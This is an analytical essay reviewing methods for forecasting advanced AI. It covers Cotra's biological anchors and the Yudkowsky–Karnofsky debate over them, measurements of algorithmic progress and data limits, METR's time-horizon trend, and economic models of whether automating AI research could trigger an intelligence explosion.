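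Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available" (GPUs are graphics chips). The winning error rate fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014 and to 3.57 per cent in 2015, when it was below the roughly 5 per cent that a trained person achieves. But the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, trained only on the photographs that the contest supplied, so a bigger dataset was not the reason for its improvement. Faster chips probably helped, but the improvement also depended on a new design, which made the network deeper and wider without adding much computation.

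## Forecasts from compute, data and algorithmic trends

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no dates for the improvements they expected from faster chips and bigger datasets. To predict when a much more advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the inputs will grow and how much of them the system will need. Past trends help with estimating growth. Estimating the amount needed is harder because nobody has built the system, so several forecasters have based their estimates on the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence.

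In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He projected from the trend in chips that supercomputers would match that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly perfect. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

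### Biological anchors

Moravec had estimated how many operations it takes to run a brain. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many it would take to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She also tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train one.

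The computation that "trained" the human brain can be counted in several ways, so Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The table gives their medians as summarised by Epoch AI. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² |
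| Genome | a brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For a network that predicts the next word, the effect is clear at once, but for one that runs a company it might take months to show. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. She gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65 per cent, the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. The last 10 per cent covered the possibility that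 every anchor was far too low.

She then projected how much compute a developer could afford. From 2025, the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

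The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. Suppose the largest training run in 2025 costs $1 billion and uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, they are now four times as efficient, so the run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. This is its effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. The anchor requires about 19 million times as much effective compute. Each year, cheaper chips multiply effective compute by 1.32, higher spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.32, a combined factor of 2.46. At that rate, effective compute grows 19-million-fold in 18.6 years, so the required amount becomes affordable in about 2044. The cap on spending would add about a year.

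Cotra did this for every anchor, using a range of values for each, and combined the results. The combined probability was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### From affordable compute to a working system

In the worked example, 2044 is the year when somebody can pay for the compute. Transformative AI will arrive that year only if the developer has everything else it needs by then, including the training data and a method that works at that scale. It must also be true that nobody could have used a cheaper method earlier. In other words, that amount of compute must be necessary, and it must be sufficient when combined with the other conditions in place by then.

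Cotra writes that her model estimates when the compute for transformative AI would be attainable, not when transformative AI will arrive. She expected its dates to be too early in the short run, because datasets, testing or regulation might hold developers back, and too late in the long run, because by 2075 somebody would probably have found another route. She therefore treated the result as a rough central estimate, which was a reasonable judgement, though nothing in the calculation supports it.

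Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this step in an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the available computing power reaches it. Forecasters therefore cannot predict the date from hardware trends without also knowing how much computing power a mind will require.

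Yudkowsky also tested the idea of steady algorithmic progress against the past. If algorithms double in efficiency every two or three years, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to match a professional Go player with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He thought this was plainly false. Researchers in 2006 could not train networks with many layers, and wider networks did not help much, so they had no way to turn much more compute into better play. The winners of a well-known machine learning prize in 2007 averaged 107 separate models because they did not know how to get the same benefit from one large model.

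Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had criticised a claim Cotra did not make. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he treated the forecast as a soft upper bound on the date. He argued that once developers can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably build it that way or by a cheaper method, so a new method would bring the date forward but the bound would still hold. He had already conceded, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the model "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker. Reading the forecast as a bound, he put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10 per cent by 2036, at 50 per cent by 2060 and at about two-thirds by 2100.

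Karnofsky's version makes a weaker assumption than a point forecast does. It requires the compute to be sufficient once people have had a few decades to solve the other problems, but not necessary, since it allows for methods that use less. Yudkowsky also denied that the compute would be sufficient. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Models descended from that design have since gone far beyond GPT-3, so the evidence here favours Karnofsky. But developers also changed how they trained the models, and nobody has run the brute-force experiment that the bound relies on.

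They also disagreed about Moravec. Yudkowsky saw him as a warning, while Karnofsky thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive compared with the common view that AI was far off. Both can be right, because a method can put an event in roughly the right half-century and still be useless for predicting the decade.

### Which assumption failed

By 2026 it was possible to compare Cotra's inputs with what had happened. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, does this with figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. She had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 per cent a year when it was nearer 200 per cent. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. (The expected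 figure is higher than the 2.46 in the example above, probably because Cotra thought spending would grow faster before 2025 than after.)

Measured in logarithms, the error in estimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She took it mostly from one study, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, meaning that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. Even the study's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been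 too low.

At a growth rate of 10.7, the gap in the worked example closes in 7 years instead of 18.6, so the date moves from 2044 to 2032. Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, and got 2030.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 33 years to cross at 2.46-fold annual growth but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold. The narrower range of dates helps a forecaster who cannot measure the threshold, provided the growth continues. It cannot continue for long in its present form, because part of it comes from rising budgets and longer training runs, and both have limits.

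Alexander concludes that the model was right in almost everything except one number. That is a fair verdict on the inputs, but the threshold cannot yet be tested, because no transformative system exists whose training compute we could compare with the anchors. The corrected date of 2030 is close to what many experts now expect, but agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than an observed outcome would be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, name the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

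### Can compute and algorithms be separated?

Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms since some base year. It lets a forecaster count a tenfold increase in training compute and a tenfold gain from better algorithms as a hundredfold increase overall, but the result depends on how A is measured.

Once every new model gets full marks on a test, the test can no longer measure further progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, which puts models that never took the same test on one scale. They then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same ability, and found that efficiency rose about sixfold each year, twice the threefold rate in Alexander's comparison. Over five years,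 the sixfold rate produces a total gain 32 times as large as the threefold rate does.

Earlier researchers had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. Most of the remainder came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, on which current language models are based. The transformer's advantage is small in small models and grows with compute.

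Suppose a model's error falls as a power of its compute, with an exponent of a for the old design and 1.25a for the new one. If the new design uses compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.25 to reach the same error. The gain from switching is the old design's compute divided by the new one's, so it grows in proportion to C^0.25. If switching halves the compute needed in a small experiment, the gain rises from twofold to twentyfold in a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute, which is a saving of 95 per cent.

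In that case, A depends on C. A forecast that extends the two trends separately counts some of the benefit of more compute as algorithmic progress, and it will be wrong if one trend stops. If developers could no longer increase their training runs, they would lose the growth in compute and the part of algorithmic progress that only appears at a larger scale. The result also supports Yudkowsky's point about Go. To match modern methods, older ones may need far more compute than the standard multiplier implies, and the multiplier grows as the task gets harder.

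In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

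If those gains came without much larger training runs, the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found cannot explain all of them. But researchers also need a great deal of compute for the experiments that show which methods work, and Cireşan's group had needed fast chips for the same reason. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute used in the final training run can therefore stay level while the compute used to develop algorithms keeps rising.

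Kaplan's figures also allow a rough check on the lifetime anchor, though not on the others. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 has an effective compute of about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms after six years of threefold yearly gains, or about 5 × 10³⁰ with sixfold gains. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor and below the short-horizon one. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so if the lifetime anchor was right, either the effects are slow to appear or something other than compute was missing.

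Regulators who single out models above a certain amount of training compute rely on the same inference from compute to capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵. A lower threshold covers more models for now, but regulators will have to keep lowering it as long as algorithms improve.

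### Running out of text

Cotra's model counts the compute needed to process the training data but does not account for whether enough data exists. Data supply soon became a practical worry for language models. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They projected that developers would reach training datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032.

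Simple arithmetic gives a date in that range. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A dataset of that size growing 2.5-fold a year would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027, a little over three years later.

The 2022 version of the projection had high-quality text running out several years sooner. Although the supply of text had changed little, Villalobos and colleagues moved the date after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could substitute for edited text, and that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. Forecasts of shortages have the same weakness as forecasts of breakthroughs, because the amount required depends on what people know how to do.

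Developers have also found substitutes in Gerschenkron's sense. One is synthetic data, which a model generates and developers filter before using it for training. Another is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A mathematics problem with a known answer can replace many worked solutions written by people.

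Kaplan's article compares how well models predict text with how well they perform after all their training. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and come from a summary in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss on text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
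| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting text, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than either, yet scores below o1. Three of Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 while predicting text almost equally well. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. So a developer unable to get more human text could still have improved its models considerably.

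So far, checkable feedback has replaced additional human text, but not the text that models first learn from. All of these models trained on an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning began, and a model must already be able to solve a problem occasionally to have any successes to learn from.

This substitute has its own prerequisite, a reliable way to check the answer. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, but it cannot easily tell whether a research direction is promising. The evaluation organisation METR included some tasks of this kind in its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also found that models are improving on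 tasks that are hard to score. The results do not show whether some of the skill carries over from checkable tasks or developers have found other ways to teach it.

### A trend without a list of conditions

METR's best-known forecast leaves out inputs and tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an explanation from 2025, describes how METR built the scale. No single test could compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs, so METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours. For each model, it fitted a curve to the chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve gives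 a 50 per cent chance of success.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years. By November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

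A forecaster who extended the six-year trend from March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. The forecast would have been right about the direction but too low by a factor of nearly four, though the new tasks are not exactly comparable with the old ones. Alexander dates the change in rate to about 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier data points.

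A trend can be a good guide even when forecasters don't know what causes it, because it will continue if the same causes keep operating in the same way. METR therefore does not have to separate the effects of compute from those of algorithms, or decide whether data is a bottleneck. However, forecasters cannot use the trend alone to predict what would happen if those causes changed, for example if chip exports stopped or a developer's budget doubled, because it includes neither chips nor budgets as variables.

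The time-horizon trend also needs a threshold to date a transition. At the current rate, the horizon will reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in September 2027. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it will do so around June 2028. But we can't infer from either date when AI will transform the economy or take over AI research unless we know what horizon that requires. Biological anchors is missing the same threshold, measured in operations instead of hours. Alexander reports that one group of forecasters guessed AI would seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months.

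The choice of tasks also affects these projections. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by Ramez Naam in November 2026, compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than tasks a computer can mark. The data are good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any 27-hour job. They are less clear evidence of the models' limits, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may not yet give a model the longest ones it could do.

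The trend alone does not show what causes it, so a forecaster who wants to know when it might break has to examine the causes. It could flatten if spending on chips stopped rising, or if the remaining tasks were ones nobody could check. It could also steepen if AI did more of the research. METR has already measured an acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

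METR may also become unable to measure the trend before the trend ends, because it needs people to do the tasks to know how long they take. A 27-hour task occupies a skilled person for more than three working days, and a 167-hour task for a month, so each doubling increases the work needed to check the next point on the graph.

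## Models in which AI automates AI research

METR's trend could steepen if AI did more of the research that produces the next AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made the extreme version of this argument in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

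Economists have since put the argument into equations, which do not support the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI could do all AI research and still improve more and more slowly, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on a few numbers, so these models offer a rule for speed, which a list of prerequisites lacks.

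### The feedback equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let E be the amount of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The number λ measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

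g = E^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1, researchers have to double their effort every time software quality doubles, just to keep the growth rate where it was. While people do the research, companies have to hire them. But suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

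g = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

In the simplest case, where β is 1, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.23 times as long. The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes if the first takes six.

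| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equation has stopped applying, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips run at a limited speed.

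Automation would still matter if r were below 1. If millions of automated researchers joined a few thousand human ones, progress could immediately become much faster and then slow down. The value of r determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, not how large the first jump is.

### How much research AI already does

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected evidence of automation inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. However, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

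None of these figures measures E. A company can produce far more code without making much more progress if something other than code was holding it back. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's report that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Agents may need several attempts at something a person would do once, and OpenAI's compute was growing at the same time.

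Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, so that compute could do 20 million researcher-days of work each day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they estimate a workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's.

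Four frictions could stop such a workforce from setting off an explosion. Ideas may become too hard to find. Training data or compute for experiments may run short. Some tasks may resist automation. And some steps, such as training runs that last three months or more, take time however many researchers there are. The equation includes only the first friction, through r.

### Estimating r from the past

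Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of AI research. If software has improved at a steady rate, researchers must have increased their effort just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, and so

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

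If software quality quadrupled when research effort doubled, r was 2. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and quality by the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields had lower bounds of 0.73 and 0.38.

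Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

Even a precise estimate of r would leave this speed uncertain, because it also depends on λ. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, but most models of this kind assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

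Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. A count of papers on language omits relevant work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a great deal to computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research budget, combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96.

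This is so close to 1 that whether r exceeds 1 depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues later derived from benchmarks, the same calculation gives about 1.6. Training compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may count gains from more chips as gains from research, which would make r too high. Most estimates also omit improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low.

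More fundamentally, the equation has to describe conditions nobody has observed. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but these models apply it to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within a few years. It also does not account for differences in researchers' ability, so it implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace any genius. For these reasons, Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to run experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

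### Compute for experiments

In the equation so far, AI researchers can make progress without any additional chips to test their ideas on. If experiments are necessary, a larger workforce may just spend longer waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When every oven in a bakery is full, another baker adds no bread, so σ between bakers and ovens is close to zero. A farmer can control weeds with more workers or more herbicide, so σ between workers and herbicide is high. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per worker.

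In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. The table gives these conditions in terms of r and β.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's share of research spending |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas become easier to find |

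In the middle case, if labour's share is one-third, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all well below that. In the last case, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

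They then tried to measure σ with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could check how far companies had shifted towards it. Their first specification used the raw amount of research compute and gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. In the second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so they counted how many experiments of nearly that size a company could afford. This gave σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour and compute hardly replace each other.

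The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments at the frontier became more expensive. Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent one-third as much on it as on training. This fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the second specification can estimate substitution only from changes in pay, prices and staff numbers. It is weak evidence for a bottleneck, but there is a good reason to prefer it to the first. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so companies may need bigger experiments as their models grow. Researchers can already predict some results from small experiments, and better predictions would reduce the need for large ones.

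A bottleneck may also come too late to matter much. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated that if σ were about 0.83, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. That pace would at first bring more than two years of progress every month, though it is not an explosion in the model's sense because fixed compute sets a ceiling.

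A reader objected in the comments on Davidson's post that the ratio of labour to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple model, but thought it weaker if the experiments that matter are nearly frontier size. Whitfill and Wu's two results differ because of the same assumption about which experiments matter.

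### Weak links

The models above start by assuming that AI does all of the research. If AI does only some of it, the tasks left to people may hold back the rest. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti use a model with a similar structure to study AI's effect on the whole economy.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long steps that must be done in sequence. If AI does 90 of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of its original time, a tenfold speedup. Only speeding up the other ten steps can shorten it further, because the first 90 already take no time. If AI also does nine of those ten instantly, the speedup becomes a hundredfold.

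Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model on this idea but lets researchers partly work around a slow task. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, the most that any amount of AI can multiply research capacity by is

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now measures substitution between tasks. With h at a tenth and no substitution, the limit is 10, as in the example. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 370. Weak links can therefore be real and still leave room for an enormous acceleration.

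In this model an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and its growth has to keep raising the limit. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute, and its growth has to supply the workers. Each has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22) from METR's time horizons, and efficiency returns of 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations.

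That percentage leaves the outcome almost completely uncertain. In the model, a better measurement of efficiency growth would do the most to reduce the uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth explodes, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth, however, differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's model improves on the earlier ones because it does not require AI to automate every task. But it assumes that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a steady proportional rate, however small it becomes. If 1 per cent of research tasks always needed a person, research capacity would eventually hit a limit. That limit might be very high, but past trends in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete are poor evidence about whether it exists.

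### The loop at its present strength

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough with people still involved. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Those 4.5 points must then double research productivity to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

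Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point has recently raised productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers overestimated the gain.

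So the loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period. But the margin is small. If r were 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 10 per cent a point. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so later points may have added more than earlier ones.

AI can also speed up its own development through feedback loops other than software. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's work was an early formal model of AI take-off. Cotra had estimated when transformative AI would arrive. Davidson asked how fast take-off would be, which requires modelling how AI affects its own development along the way. Later work has asked the same question using models with more feedback.

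*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in one sector as helping research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

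Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense, since a factory can make more chips without a new idea for each one. The two chip routes are also slower than software, because people have to build the factories and power stations first.

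### What the models derive and what they assume

The condition that r must exceed 1, the conditions on σ and Tadepalli's two requirements all follow from the equation, but most of these models assume full automation rather than derive it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* begins "upon the creation of AI systems capable of fully automating AI R&D", and Chan and colleagues also assume full automation when they derive r. We can use such a model to predict how fast progress would be after full automation, but not when or whether AI will reach that point.

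The models also assume that companies run as many AI researchers as they can. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people doing work that AI could do. Compute used to serve paying customers is also unavailable for running AI researchers.

People who discuss intelligence explosions often skip these steps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample is not representative, since 182 people were invited and some of those who accepted had published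 on the subject. But the interviews suggest that Good's inference from automation to explosion is still common among experts.

### The population singularity of November 2026

An earlier feedback law shows that an equation can fit the past and still predict the future badly. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve made population inversely proportional to the time left until Friday 13 November 2026, so population would double each time the remaining time halved and become infinite on that date. From 3 billion in 1960, it should have reached 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010.

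*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites a 1993 model by Michael Kremer in which population and technology grow along a curve with the same form as the feedback equation for AI when λ − β equals 1. Population and technology roughly followed such a curve for most of human history. The model has a plausible mechanism, in which more people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people.

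The forecast was fairly accurate for three decades. The world had about 5.6 billion people in 1993. But by 2010 it had only 7 billion, and the predicted date of the singularity has now passed. Population fell short of the forecast because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because the world had run out of food or ideas. Better technology therefore no longer led to faster population growth. Nobody could have seen from the population figures before 1960 that this link could break, because it had held for so long.

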